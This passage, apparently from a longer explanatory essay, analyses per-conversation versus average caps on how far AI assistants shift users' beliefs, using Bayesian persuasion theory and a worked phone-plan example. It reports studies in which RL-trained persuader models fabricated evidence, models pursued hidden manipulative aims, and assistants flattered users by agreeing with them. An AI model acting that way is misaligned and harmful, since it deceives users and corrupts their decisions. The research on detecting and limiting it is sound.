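# Limits on how far AI assistants may change users' beliefs: in each conversation or on average across users

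## The question and the basic model of persuasion

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer people in ordinary language. People consult them about health, money, purchases and politics, and some come away with changed beliefs. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a range of laboratory studies have found measurable changes in people's beliefs after they interact with AI systems, and the systems often persuade at least as well as non-expert humans. Much of this influence is harmless or useful, as when a user learns that a rumour is false. Some of it is manipulation, meaning influence on a person's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. Manipulation is hard to detect, and measures against it may also make assistants less useful.

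One possible safeguard leaves aside the question of which influence is manipulative and limits how far beliefs may move. A developer could adopt either of two rules:

- No conversation moves a user's belief by more than 10 percentage points.
- The mean movement over all users is no more than 10 percentage points.

The rules differ, although they sound alike. Suppose four users each discuss a claim with an assistant. Before and after the conversation, each user reports how probable they think the claim is.

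| User | Before | After | Movement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna | 50% | 51% | 1 point |
| Ben | 40% | 42% | 2 points |
| Carla | 70% | 73% | 3 points |
| Dev | 30% | 60% | 30 points |

The movements add up to 36 points, so the mean is 9 and the assistant complies with the second rule. It breaks the first because of Dev, who went from doubting the claim to thinking it more likely than not. An assistant that complies with the first rule must also comply with the second, because if every movement is 10 points or less, so is the mean. The first rule is therefore stricter when both use the same number.

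*Bayesian Persuasion under Ex Ante and Ex Post Constraints* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and Zabarnyi, 2021) defines an ex post constraint as a condition that every possible resulting belief must meet, and an ex ante constraint as one that only the average must meet. For AI assistants, plainer names for these are "per-conversation limit" and "average limit", respectively. The paper's main example is an advertising platform that tells advertisers something about the person who is about to see an ad. Applying the two constraints to AI assistants is an inference from the paper's general model that the paper itself does not make.

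### Beliefs as probabilities

Both rules treat a belief as a probability. A user's *prior* is the probability she gives a claim before a conversation, and her *posterior* is the probability she gives it afterwards. The belief shift is the change from prior to posterior. There are several ways to measure it, and for now we use percentage points.

How far should a message move her? Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for learning from evidence, gives the answer:

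posterior = (prior × chance of the message if the claim is true) ÷ (overall chance of the message)

Say her prior is 0.3, and the assistant answers "probably true" for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Out of 1,000 such conversations, 300 concern a true claim, and the assistant answers "probably true" in 240 of them. The other 700 concern a false claim, and it gives the same answer in 140 of them. So 380 users read "probably true", and the claim is true for 240 of them, which makes their posterior 240/380, or about 0.63. The claim is true for 60 of the 620 users who get the other answer, so their posterior is 60/620, or about 0.10.

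The calculation requires both percentages, 80 and 20. A user who does not know how often the assistant gives that answer when the answer is wrong cannot work out how much evidence it provides.

### The Kamenica–Gentzkow model

The standard theory of persuasion by selective information comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which examines whether a *sender* can profitably persuade a *receiver* who is fully rational and knows exactly what the sender is doing. In the opening example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. The judge starts with a 0.3 probability of guilt and convicts if that probability reaches at least 0.5.

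The same numbers can describe an assistant. Suppose it works for a phone company and the claim is "the more expensive plan would save you money", which is true of 30% of customers. The user knows this figure but not whether the claim is true of her, and the assistant has usage records that show whether it is. She considers wrongly accepting the claim as bad as wrongly rejecting it, so she accepts it if she thinks the probability that it is true is at least 0.5. The assistant scores 1 if she accepts the claim and 0 if she does not, whether or not it is true.

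Events then run in a fixed order, which Kamenica (2019), in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*, sets out in six steps. In the terms of the adviser example they are:

1. The assistant's developer chooses a messaging policy, which gives the probability of each message when the claim is true and when it is false.
2. The user learns the policy.
3. Chance settles whether the claim is true for this user.
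4. Chance picks the message, with the probabilities that the policy prescribes for that case.
5. The user reads the message and updates by Bayes' rule.
6. She accepts or rejects.

The model depends most on its first two steps. The sender commits to a policy in advance, so it cannot look at the facts and then pick whichever message would work best. Kamenica and Gentzkow concede that this *commitment* is a strong assumption, and list settings that come close to it. American prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical researchers must register a trial before they enrol patients if they want to publish in a major journal. Schools grade by a known policy, and Kamenica's later reading of that case applies best to assistants. On that reading, a school may well know each student's ability before it decides how to grade, but this does not undermine the model as long as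 there are many students and employers know how grades relate to ability. An assistant that answers very many people in the same way is arguably in the same position, if someone can find out how often its recommendations are right.

A policy cannot raise Bayesian users' beliefs on average. In the earlier example, 38% of users ended at about 0.63 and 62% at about 0.10, so the weighted average is 0.24 + 0.06 = 0.30, exactly the prior. This holds for every policy. A message raises belief because it is rarer when the claim is false, so its absence must lower belief by a compensating amount. Kamenica and Gentzkow call a set of posteriors that averages to the prior *Bayes plausible*, and they also prove the converse, that some policy can produce any Bayes-plausible set of posteriors. Since the average movement of Bayesian users is always zero, the second of the two rules at the start, the average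 limit, restricts nothing unless it counts the size of each movement without its sign.

The converse makes the sender's problem much easier, because it can choose posteriors directly without considering wording. Suppose we plot the assistant's payoff against the user's belief. In the adviser example, the payoff is 0 for every belief below 0.5 and jumps to 1 at 0.5. A policy with two messages corresponds to two points on this graph, one on each side of the prior. The policy's average payoff is the height, at the prior, of the straight line joining those points, so the best policy is the one whose line is highest there. The best average payoffs for all possible priors form the *concave envelope* of the payoff, which is the lowest curve that never bends upwards and never falls below the graph. The sender gains from persuasion at any prior where the envelope lies above the payoff.

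### The adviser example without a limit

Here the envelope rises in a straight line from 0 at belief 0 to 1 at belief 0.5, then stays flat. At a prior of 0.3, its height is 0.6. This point lies on the line segment between beliefs 0 and 0.5, so those are the two posteriors, and Bayes plausibility determines how often each occurs. If a share q of users end at 0.5 and the rest at 0, then 0.5q = 0.3, so q = 0.6.

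Under the policy behind these posteriors, the probability of a message in a given state is the posterior probability of that state times the frequency of the message, divided by the prior probability of the state. The assistant therefore recommends the plan with probability 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.3 = 1 when the claim is true and 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.7 = 3/7 when it is false. Among 1,000 users, it recommends the plan to all 300 whom the plan suits and to 300 of the 700 whom it does not, and tells the other 400 that the plan is not for them. All 600 users who receive a recommendation accept, twice as many as the plan suits.

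No policy can do better, because users accept a recommendation only when it is right at least half the time. It can be right for only 300 users, so at most 600 can accept.

Talking to the assistant does not improve the user's decisions. Without the conversation, she rejects the claim and is right in 700 cases out of 1,000. After it, she is right in the 300 cases where she accepts a true claim and the 400 where she rejects a false one, which is also 700.

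| Policy | Users who accept | Users who decide correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No conversation | 0% | 70% |
| The assistant always reveals the truth | 30% | 100% |
| The assistant's best policy | 60% | 70% |

In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) study an AI sender that wants a human to answer "yes" to as many questions as possible. They prove that the user's accuracy plus her rate of acceptance is at most one plus the prior. In the adviser example this limit is 1.3, so if her acceptance rate is 0.6, her accuracy is at most 0.7. The same limit holds for any number of independent claims. If the claims are correlated, the user can be more accurate than she would have been from her prior alone, but by a factor of at most 3/2. The largest gain in their worked examples, with six claims, is a factor of 39/31, or about 1.26.

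The conversation does not leave her worse off either. A Bayesian user never loses on average from a message, since she could always ignore it. But full disclosure would have given her 100% instead of 70%. Within the model, then, a limit cannot be justified on the grounds that the conversation harms users compared with silence.

Without a limit, the assistant's best policy breaks both rules. Beliefs rise by 20 points for 60% of users and fall by 30 points for the other 40%, so every conversation changes a belief by more than 10 points, and the average size of the change is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 = 24 points. The larger change occurs among the 400 users who correctly learn that the plan is not for them.

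### What the model takes for granted

Messages in the model are truthful but selective. They are truthful even for the 300 users who are recommended a plan that will cost them money, because a user who knows the policy learns from "recommended" only that she belongs to a group in which half would save, which is true. If the assistant wrote "this plan will save you money" to someone who took the sentence literally, it would be lying, and the model would no longer apply to the conversation.

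Critics first attack the assumption of commitment. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, object that AI advisers speak after they have seen the facts and cannot bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify. They prefer the older theory of *cheap talk*, in which an informed sender can say anything without penalty and the receiver discounts it accordingly. They gave language models a number between 0 and 1 and a payoff that rose if the receiver guessed somewhat too high. Cheap-talk theory predicts vague answers here. On a scale where 1 means full disclosure, the theory allowed scores between 0.18 and 0.53, depending on the conflict of interest, but the models scored between 0.82 and 0.96. They mostly reported the true number plus their own bias, which a receiver who knows the bias can subtract. Some reasoning models could give the vague answers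 the theory predicts once the prompt told them how many intervals to divide the range into.

The objection is a fair description, but it matters less for the study of limits, because Kamenica and Gentzkow show that a sender with commitment gains at least as much as it would in any other communication game with the same receiver. Sixty per cent is therefore a ceiling in the adviser example if the user is Bayesian, whatever the assistant can promise. *Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to do without advance commitment by having the persuader describe its own honesty inside the message, for example by saying how likely it would be to lie if the car on offer were bad. With GPT-5 as the persuader and the full numerical set-up in its prompt, other models accepted in 98% of cases, against 63% for a simple appeal. However, nothing holds the persuader to the odds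 it declares, so a user who believes them is relying on another claim she cannot check.

The model also has only one type of user, with one prior, one threshold and no other source of information. The optimal policy relies on this by leaving her exactly indifferent at 0.5. If she needed 0.51, the same messages would persuade nobody, and the best possible acceptance rate would be 0.3/0.51, or about 59%. Kamenica and Gentzkow extend the model to receivers with private information, whose responses the sender can only partly predict, which makes the sharp step in the payoff smoother. Real users also do not reliably follow Bayes' rule.

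In the basic model, a message affects beliefs only through how often it occurs in each state, so tone and emphasis have no effect. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds a *framing*, such as a slogan, which carries no information about the state but shifts the user's prior. In the adviser example, suppose a warm introduction lifts the user's prior from 0.3 to 0.4 while the true share of suitable customers stays at 30%. The assistant can now recommend the plan to two in three of the users it does not suit, because the user's belief after a recommendation is still 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 2/3) = 0.5. Acceptance rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 2/3, or about 77%, and the user's accuracy drops to about 53%. With no conversation it would have been 70%, so the guarantee that the conversation cannot leave her worse off depends on her starting from an accurate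 prior.

### Testing and training language models with the theory

Researchers have begun to use the model to design experiments in which language models act as both sender and receiver. Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, turned collections of human debates into 475 test cases. A sender model argued for a claim, and a receiver model, Llama-3.1-8B, reported its stance on a seven-point scale. The strongest sender, DeepSeek-R1, moved the receiver by an average of 0.23 points in a single round and 1.27 points over three rounds. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for results, raised the three-round gain of a small 3-billion-parameter model from 0.21 to 0.38 points.

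These figures may not apply well to people. When Cheng and You kept DeepSeek-R1 as the sender and replaced the receiver with Mistral-7B, the single-round gain went from 0.23 to 1.48, so the choice of receiver mattered more than most differences between senders. But they also asked 45 people to judge 149 of the transcripts, and found that the receiver's updates were reasonable in direction and size. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) tried to make the receivers more lifelike by instructing or training them to follow particular formulas for updating, including some that stay too close to the prior. Small senders trained against a mixture of such receivers achieved 2.5% to 12% more belief change than those trained only against Bayesian ones.

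The assumption that messages are truthful does not hold up well under this kind of training. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) used records of historical trials at the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. The sender was a prosecutor with a fixed list of evidence, rewarded almost entirely for shifting the receiver's belief towards conviction. With a sceptical receiver whose belief started at 0.1, training raised one small model's average shift from 0.49 to 0.86, out of a possible 0.9. The model also went from inventing about one piece of evidence per case to inventing more than six. A Bayesian receiver that had an accurate prior and knew the sender's policy could not have shifted upwards on average, so these receivers were accepting much of what the sender said on trust.

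Wei and colleagues then subtracted a penalty from the reward for each deceptive or coercive tactic. Combined with written guidance and a stronger model's examples of persuasion without these tactics, the penalty cut their use by 72% in one model and 61% in another. Both models still became more persuasive than before training, though by less than with the unrestricted reward. Misleading tactics were harder to remove than coercive ones. In 8,800 transcripts from the same court cases, invented evidence and pressure on the receiver were associated with larger belief shifts, but so was plain logical argument, so an observer could not have told from the size of a shift alone which of them had produced it.

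## What is being limited: measures, baselines and units

The two 10-point rules leave open whether a rise in one user's belief can offset a fall in another's, and whether it counts against the assistant when a user gives up a false rumour or when ten conversations each move her by a point. The answers depend on how movement is measured, which starting belief it is measured from, and whether the cap applies to a message, a conversation, a person or a population.

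### Four measures of a belief shift

Write p for the prior and p′ for the posterior. For the recommendation in the adviser example, which moves the user from 0.3 to 0.5, the four candidate measures come to:

- Signed shift, p′ − p: 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, or 20 percentage points upwards.
- Absolute shift, |p′ − p|: 0.2, with no direction.
- Change in log-odds, ln[p′/(1 − p′)] − ln[p/(1 − p)]: ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.3/0.7) = +0.85.
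- KL divergence, p′ ln(p′/p) + (1 − p′) ln[(1 − p′)/(1 − p)]: 0.5 ln(0.5/0.3) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.7) = 0.255 − 0.168 = 0.087 nats.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence comes from information theory and measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its unit is the nat when it is calculated with natural logarithms.

For a Bayesian user, one who knows the messaging policy and updates by Bayes' rule, the change in log-odds is the natural logarithm of the message's probability if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The assistant recommends the plan to every user it suits and to 3/7 of the others, so a recommendation is 7/3 times as likely when the plan suits the user, and the log-odds rise by ln(7/3), or about 0.85. A cap on the change in log-odds therefore limits the strength of the evidence in a message, whatever the user believed beforehand.

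The measures rank other moves quite differently:

| Move | Absolute shift | Change in log-odds | KL divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% to 50% | 20 points | +0.85 | 0.087 |
| 79% to 99% | 20 points | +3.27 | 0.193 |
| 30% to 0% | 30 points | infinite | 0.357 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 0.9 points | −2.31 | 0.007 |

The last row could be a patient's belief about the risk of a side effect. A tenfold drop in perceived risk may well change what she does, but it is large only on the log-odds measure. In the row above, though, a message that makes someone certain exceeds any log-odds cap, however high, so the assistant could never tell the 400 unsuitable customers for certain that the plan is not for them.

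For one user with a known prior, a per-conversation limit in absolute shift, log-odds or KL divergence sets a range of permitted posteriors. If each cap just allows a rise from 30% to 50%, the lowest permitted belief is 10% under absolute shift, about 12% under KL divergence and about 16% under log-odds. These differences are modest, but the choice of measure matters more under an average limit, because it determines how many small shifts the assistant can trade for a large one. A fall from 30% to 0% uses as much of the allowance as one and a half rises from 30% to 50% in absolute terms, and as much as about four in KL divergence.

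Babichenko and colleagues write both limits as a ceiling on some function of the posterior. Their general theory allows any continuous function, and they suggest KL divergence from the prior for privacy.

Frankel and Kamenica (2019), in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, offer a test for choosing among measures. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of the news to someone facing some decision. They prove that a measure is valid exactly when it is zero for news that changes nothing, is never negative, and gives the same expected total whatever order the messages arrive in. KL divergence and squared distance meet these conditions, but plain distance and all other metrics in the mathematical sense do not.

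The failure matters in practice because a valid measure must also give the same expected total whether the assistant delivers its news in one message or two. Suppose the assistant tells every user the truth in one conversation. Then 30% of users rise by 70 points and 70% fall by 30, an average absolute shift of 42 points. If it instead uses its best policy first and reveals the truth in a second conversation, the first conversation shifts users by an average of 24 points. The second moves the 60% of users who stand at 0.5 by another 50 points each, which adds 30 to the average. The total is now 54 points, although every user ends with the same belief as in the one-conversation case. In KL divergence, the total is 0.611 nats in both cases.

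Frankel and Kamenica's approach also distinguishes how far news moves a user's belief from how useful it is to her. If she acts differently above and below 0.5, news is valuable only if it moves her belief past 0.5, and its value is the distance beyond. Moving from 0.49 to 0.9 is therefore worth 0.4, while moving from 0.51 to 0.9 is worth nothing. Neither shift in the adviser example has any value by this measure, since one leaves her decision unchanged and the other stops exactly at the threshold. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) takes a related approach to experimental data, with categories for users who switch to the AI's position, grow surer of a position they already shared with it, or lose conviction in an opposing one.

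### What a signed average can and cannot show

Bayesian users' signed shifts average zero under every messaging policy, and the proof is short. The posterior after a message m is

p′(m) = P(claim true and m) ÷ P(m)

Weight each posterior by the probability of its message, and P(m) cancels:

Σ P(m) p′(m) = Σ P(claim true and m) = P(claim true) = p

Even a one-point cap on the signed average therefore allows the policy that gets 60% of users to accept.

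When users do not know the policy, the signed average can measure a systematic bias. Suppose they mistake the assistant's recommendations for the more reliable messages in the earlier example, which occurred for 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones. Their belief that the plan suits them rises to 0.63 if they get a recommendation and falls to 0.10 if they do not. The assistant recommends the plan to 60% of them, so their average posterior is 0.6 × 0.632 + 0.4 × 0.097 = 0.418. That is nearly 12 points above the prior of 0.30, although the plan still suits only 30% of them.

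However, a signed average above zero does not prove that the assistant misled anyone. In *Information Validates the Prior*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020) start from the fact that a Bayesian expects no change in her own belief on average. An observer with a different prior does expect a change. If there are only two states, the observer expects messages to move the user's belief towards the observer's prior, and more informative messages to move it further. Say the plan suits 50% of customers but users think it suits 30%. An assistant that sends the 80/20 messages to users who know its policy raises their average belief from 0.3 to 0.36. An assistant that always reveals the truth raises it to 0.5. A tight cap on the signed average would prevent an assistant from correcting a common mistake.

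An average shift of zero also doesn't show that the assistant had no effect, because opposite shifts cancel. Suppose an assistant flatters everyone by agreeing with them. Five hundred users who lean towards a claim go from 60% to 80% confidence in it, and 500 who lean against it go from 40% to 20%. The signed average is zero, but the average absolute shift is 20 points and the gap between the groups has tripled.

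Frankel and Kamenica describe a check, due to Augenblick and Rabin, that can catch some errors of this kind. If users are Bayesian, their average squared shift must equal the average fall in their uncertainty, where a user who gives a claim probability p has uncertainty p(1 − p). For the over-trusting users, the squared shifts average 0.082 but uncertainty falls by an average of only 0.035, so their beliefs move much more than the information justifies.

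Signed and absolute figures can differ widely. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people discussed everyday questions, such as whether to start investing, with GPT-4o. In some conditions the model pursued a hidden aim, either harmful or benign. Participants rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The average absolute shift was about 16 points, but the median signed shift was near zero.

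Some of those 16 points may be noise, which can only add to an absolute measure. If a person's answers vary at random with a standard deviation of 5 points, two answers will differ by an average of 5 to 6 points even without any influence.

One remedy is to count shifts towards the assistant's goal as positive and shifts away from it as negative. Random noise then tends to cancel, while pushes towards different goals on different topics add up. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) used this approach with 488 people who took advice from a model with a harmful hidden objective. Participants who saw on-screen notices identifying the model's manipulative tactics and hidden incentives shifted 78% less towards the objective than those who saw no notices. The experimenters had set the goal, but an auditor of a commercial assistant would first have to find out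 whether it has one.

### KL divergence as a measure of information

The average KL divergence from the prior also measures how much the assistant reveals. Take the divergence after each message, multiply it by the probability of the message, and add up the results. Since P(m) times the posterior probability of a state s is the joint probability of m and s, the sum is

Σ P(m, s) ln[P(m, s) ÷ (P(m) × P(s))]

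over all messages and both states. This is the definition of *mutual information*, which is zero exactly when the messages are independent of the truth. It is a property of the whole experiment and not of one realised posterior, as *Bayesian Effective Dimension from Information Growth* (2025) points out, so the identity applies to an average limit and has no counterpart for a per-conversation one.

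In the adviser example, the assistant's best policy conveys 0.6 × 0.087 + 0.4 × 0.357 = 0.195 nats on average, about a third of the 0.611 nats that full disclosure would convey. A limit on average KL divergence thus limits how informative the assistant can be, and an assistant that always reveals the truth has the highest average divergence.

The same limit can arise without a regulator. *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (Le Treust and Tomala, 2019) derives it for a sender whose channel to the receiver is noisy or allows too few messages. The paper also uses a standard inequality, which implies that for a single claim the average absolute shift in belief is at most the square root of half the mutual information in nats. A cap of 0.02 nats would therefore keep the average absolute shift of Bayesian users to 10 points or less. The bound is not tight, since it gives 31 points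 for the adviser's best policy when the actual average shift is 24.

The identity does not hold for users who misjudge the policy. An assistant that recommends the plan to everybody conveys no information. Users who mistake its recommendation for one of the 80/20 messages still raise their belief to 0.63, a divergence of 0.23 nats each, but an auditor who calculated only how informative the messages were would report zero.

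### Shifts from what?

All the shifts so far use the user's prior as the baseline. It is the easiest baseline to measure but often the wrong one, as three invented cases show.

A user thinks a false rumour is 80% likely to be true, when the evidence supports 5%, and the assistant lowers her estimate to 20%. A conversation about the weather would have left it at 80%.

Another user gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning. Results that come in during the day justify raising that to 90%, and she ends up at 90% whether or not she discusses the election with the assistant.

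A third user thinks there is a 10% chance that her child's car seat is dangerous. A recall notice would have raised her estimate to 70%, which the evidence warrants, but the assistant persuades her to ignore the notice, so she stays at 10%.

| Case | Distance from the prior | Distance from the belief after a neutral conversation | Distance from what the evidence supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
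| False rumour | 60 points | 60 points | 15 points |
| Election | 60 points | 0 points | 0 points |
| Recall | 0 points | 60 points | 60 points |

If change is measured from the prior, a 10-point limit rules out correcting the rumour but permits the dangerous advice about the car seat, and the effect of the news would count against the assistant. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt similarly object that if developers reward models for leaving views unchanged, the models might stop users from changing their minds even when the users want to.

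Comparing against a neutral conversation accounts for the effects of news and for random variation in people's answers, which is why experimenters use control groups. But because no user has both conversations, the comparison measures the average effect on a group, not the effect on one person. It therefore suits an average limit much better than a limit on each conversation.

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) uses this type of comparison in a proposed rule for AI systems that change people's preferences. The rule caps the distance between a person's expected preferences under the system's policy and under a baseline policy, which might be minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. Because the rule averages preferences before measuring the distance, opposite changes can cancel here too. If it were applied to the beliefs of a whole population, it would register no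 change from the flattering assistant. Measuring each person's distance before averaging would avoid this, but it would require comparing the same person under both policies, which no experiment can do.

Correcting the rumour counts as an improvement against only one of the three baselines, the evidence. For factual beliefs that shape preferences, Kanwal and Tran include a rule that the expected error, relative to an evidential standard, must not grow. One of the error measures they mention is the Brier score, which for a single claim is the squared gap between the belief and the truth (1 if true, 0 if false). In the adviser example, the average score is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21 before the conversation and 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 after it, so the assistant's best policy satisfies the rule. Yet for the 300 users in 1,000 who wrongly accept, the error rises from 0.09 to 0.25.

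Kanwal and Tran exclude moral disagreement from the rule and advise caution where reliable evidence is scarce. Whoever sets the evidential standard would gain considerable power over what users believe.

### Deliberation as a baseline

Evidence does not settle many political questions. For these, *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an assistant's influence on people's views with how their views change when they deliberate together.

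In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens answer questions about proposals, read balanced briefing material, discuss the proposals in small groups, question competing experts and then answer the same questions again. Hewitt and colleagues used four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with 2,460 participants in all. The 65 proposals they selected concerned taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the behaviour of chatbots.

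They then recruited 4,088 Americans. Each person rated the proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models (including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4), and rated the proposals again. About three quarters, chosen at random, discussed the topic they had just rated, and the rest discussed travel. The models were not told to persuade.

People who discussed their topic changed their ratings by an average of 0.94 points on the American policy questions and 1.30 points on the chatbot questions, counting changes in either direction. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it in the conversations. This association was significant for both sets of questions (p = 0.02 and p = 0.01), and Hewitt and colleagues found no evidence of it in the travel group. The six models had very similar effects.

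The polls brought people's opinions closer together, but the conversations did not. In the polls, the standard deviation of opinions fell by 0.13 points and the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31. After the conversations, the standard deviation was about 0.1 points higher and the partisan gap had hardly changed. The increase in spread was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, but did not test this.

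The study's test is not enough to make deliberation the baseline for a limit, because it does not compare the size of the changes. It uses a correlation to check whether the two sets of changes go in the same direction, so an assistant that moved opinion twice as far as deliberation on every proposal would have the same correlation as one that matched it. The comparison also uses one average per proposal, so it could support an average limit but could not be used to judge a single conversation.

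Kroner Dale and colleagues also don't want developers to aim for a perfect correlation. A model could move users in the right direction with faulty arguments, and a poll with a different random sample might have come out differently. Polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out immigration. Experts have to choose what goes into the briefing material. Sometimes a model might have better information than the participants did, and its departure from the poll would then be an improvement.

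### Messages, conversations, people and populations

In the basic model a conversation consists of one message, so a cap per message and a cap per conversation are the same. In real conversations, which go back and forth, the two can differ. Suppose the assistant's first reply raises a user's belief from 30% to 50%, she objects, and its second reply brings her back to 32%. A 10-point cap per message forbids both replies, while a 10-point cap per conversation allows them because the net change is only 2 points. If ten replies add 3 points each, every reply is within the per-message cap, but the 30-point total exceeds the per-conversation cap.

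The same difficulty arises between one conversation and the next. A *cumulative limit* caps how far one person's belief may move from its starting point over all her conversations. Kanwal and Tran want to control both the speed and the total amount of change, with a bound at every step and a budget for the whole period. But at each step they measure the entire gap that has opened so far, including what earlier steps contributed. Their bound on each step therefore works more like a cumulative limit, and their budget depends on how long a gap lasts. A 10-point gap that opens once and persists for 30 steps uses up 300 points of the budget.

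A limit on the average shift in users' beliefs must specify how the average is weighted. Suppose nine users have one conversation each and shift by 20 points, while a tenth has 91 conversations and does not shift. The average shift is 1.8 points per conversation but 18 points per user, so the weighting determines whether the assistant complies with a 10-point limit.

The expectation in the theory is another kind of average. Babichenko and colleagues define it over the states and messages that a single receiver with a given prior may encounter, and they describe it as a restriction on communication that repeats over time. They also mention protecting groups, since an advertiser learns little about a population's shopping habits if posteriors stay close to the prior on average. But in that example the advertiser is the receiver and the protected people are the subject of the messages, whereas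 a limit on an AI assistant has to protect the receiver.

The expectation can be read as an average over users only if all users have the same prior, that prior matches the true proportion of users for whom the claim holds, the assistant follows the same policy with everyone, and the users' cases are independent. Le Treust and Tomala study a similar setting with many independent copies of one persuasion problem, but a single receiver faces all the copies. Their sender can therefore gain by covering several problems with one message, which an assistant cannot do when each user sees only her own conversation.

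The phone-plan example fits these assumptions because the plan suits some customers and not others. The assumptions fail when everyone asks about the same claim, such as whether a new tax will lower rents, because the claim is either true for every user or false for every user. Suppose all users start at 0.3, know the assistant's policy and receive independently drawn 80/20 messages. Their average belief moves to 0.52 if the claim is true and to 0.20 if it is false. As Kartik and colleagues note, a Bayesian's expected belief in something always rises if the thing is true. The signed average change returns to zero only over many such claims, 30% of them true. An auditor would therefore have to average over claims as well as users before treating a departure from zero as evidence of bias.

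## A limit in every conversation

A per-conversation limit raises no question of how to weight users or claims, because it applies to each conversation separately. Babichenko and colleagues define such a limit, an ex post constraint, by a continuous function f of the posterior and a number c. A messaging policy complies if

f(posterior) ≤ c for every posterior that can occur.

How often a posterior occurs makes no difference. A policy that exceeds the limit in one conversation out of a million does not comply.

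The condition restricts a user's final belief to a range. If f is the absolute shift and c is 0.1, a user who starts at 30% must finish between 20% and 40%. The range need not be centred on the prior. Babichenko and colleagues suggest preventing discrimination in advertising with a function that keeps the probability of every population group above a minimum. Applied to a single claim, the same function could keep every user's belief between 5% and 95%, wherever she started.

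### The adviser example with a cap

The concave-envelope method still finds the assistant's best policy if we draw the payoff graph only over the allowed beliefs. A forbidden belief is in effect one that gives the assistant a payoff of minus infinity. Yoder (2023) proves in *Extended Real-Valued Information Design* that the method works with such payoffs, provided that the allowed beliefs form an unbroken range (or, with more than two states, a convex set) and the prior lies inside it.

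In the adviser example, a cap of c on the absolute shift allows beliefs from 0.3 − c to 0.3 + c, or from 0 upwards once c exceeds 0.3. If c is below 0.2, no allowed belief reaches 0.5 and nobody accepts. If c is between 0.2 and 0.3, the best line joins the lowest allowed belief to 0.5. Let q be the share of users who end at 0.5. Their posteriors must average to the prior, so

0.5q + (0.3 − c)(1 − q) = 0.3, which gives q = c/(c + 0.2).

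When c is 0.3 or more, the lowest allowed belief is 0, and the assistant can use the same policy as without a limit.

| Cap | Beliefs after the conversation | Accept, out of 1,000 | Wrongly accept | Wrongly reject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 20 points | all below 50% | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| 20 points | 10% or 50% | 500 | 250 | 50 |
| 25 points | 5% or 50% | 556 | 278 | 22 |
| 30 points or more | 0% or 50% | 600 | 300 | 0 |

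In every row 300 users decide wrongly, as many as with no conversation, because no message raises a user's belief that the plan suits her past 50%, the point where accepting and rejecting are equally good for her. The cap changes who the 300 are. Without it, they are all people who took a plan that costs them money. With a cap of 20 points, they include 50 people who turned down a plan that would have saved them money. Under that cap, the belief of a user who gets no recommendation can't fall below 10%, so the plan must suit one in ten of these users.

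With a limit of 20 points, only the restriction on falls constrains the assistant. If the rule capped only rises, the assistant could go back to posteriors of 0 and 0.5, and 60% of users would accept. Since rises and falls must balance, limiting the size of falls also reduces the number of users whose beliefs can rise to 0.5.

### The jump at 20 points

Raising the cap from just under 20 points to 20 takes acceptance from zero to 50%, and the next 10 points raise it only to 60%. Acceptance jumps because users switch from rejecting to accepting when their belief reaches 0.5. With a 20-point cap, the assistant can raise belief by 20 points for half the users, which brings them to 0.5, and lower it by 20 points for the other half. At exactly 20 points, the result also depends on the standard assumption that an undecided user does what the assistant prefers.

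The same is true of any user whose prior is below her threshold but at least half of it. The smallest cap that lets her accept at all lets her accept 50% of the time. If her prior is below half her threshold, the smallest such cap has no effect. For example, a user who starts at 20% and accepts at 50% needs to rise by 30 points. A 30-point cap allows her any belief from 0% to 50%, and the assistant wouldn't go outside that range anyway, so she accepts 40% of the time with or without the cap.

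A cap therefore fully protects a decision only if it is smaller than the distance between the user's prior and her threshold. That distance differs from user to user, and whoever sets the cap will rarely know it. With a 10-point cap, the assistant cannot win over anyone who starts at 30%, but it can still get two thirds of the users who start at 45% to accept, compared with 90% without a cap.

The jump is less sharp if users differ in ways the assistant cannot see. If they all start at 30% but their thresholds are spread evenly from 40% to 60%, acceptance rises steadily from zero at a cap of 10 points to 25% at 20 points and 50% at 30 points, then levels off.

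The share of users who accept the plan when the cap is 20 points could also be larger than the model's 50%. That figure depends on users following Bayes' rule, under which some users' beliefs must fall to balance the rises in others'. If users instead take recommendations on trust, the assistant can recommend the plan to everyone, raise each user's belief by 20 points and have them all accept. The result that nobody accepts when the cap is below 20 points does not depend on Bayes' rule, only on the cap holding for users' actual beliefs.

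### Why two messages are enough

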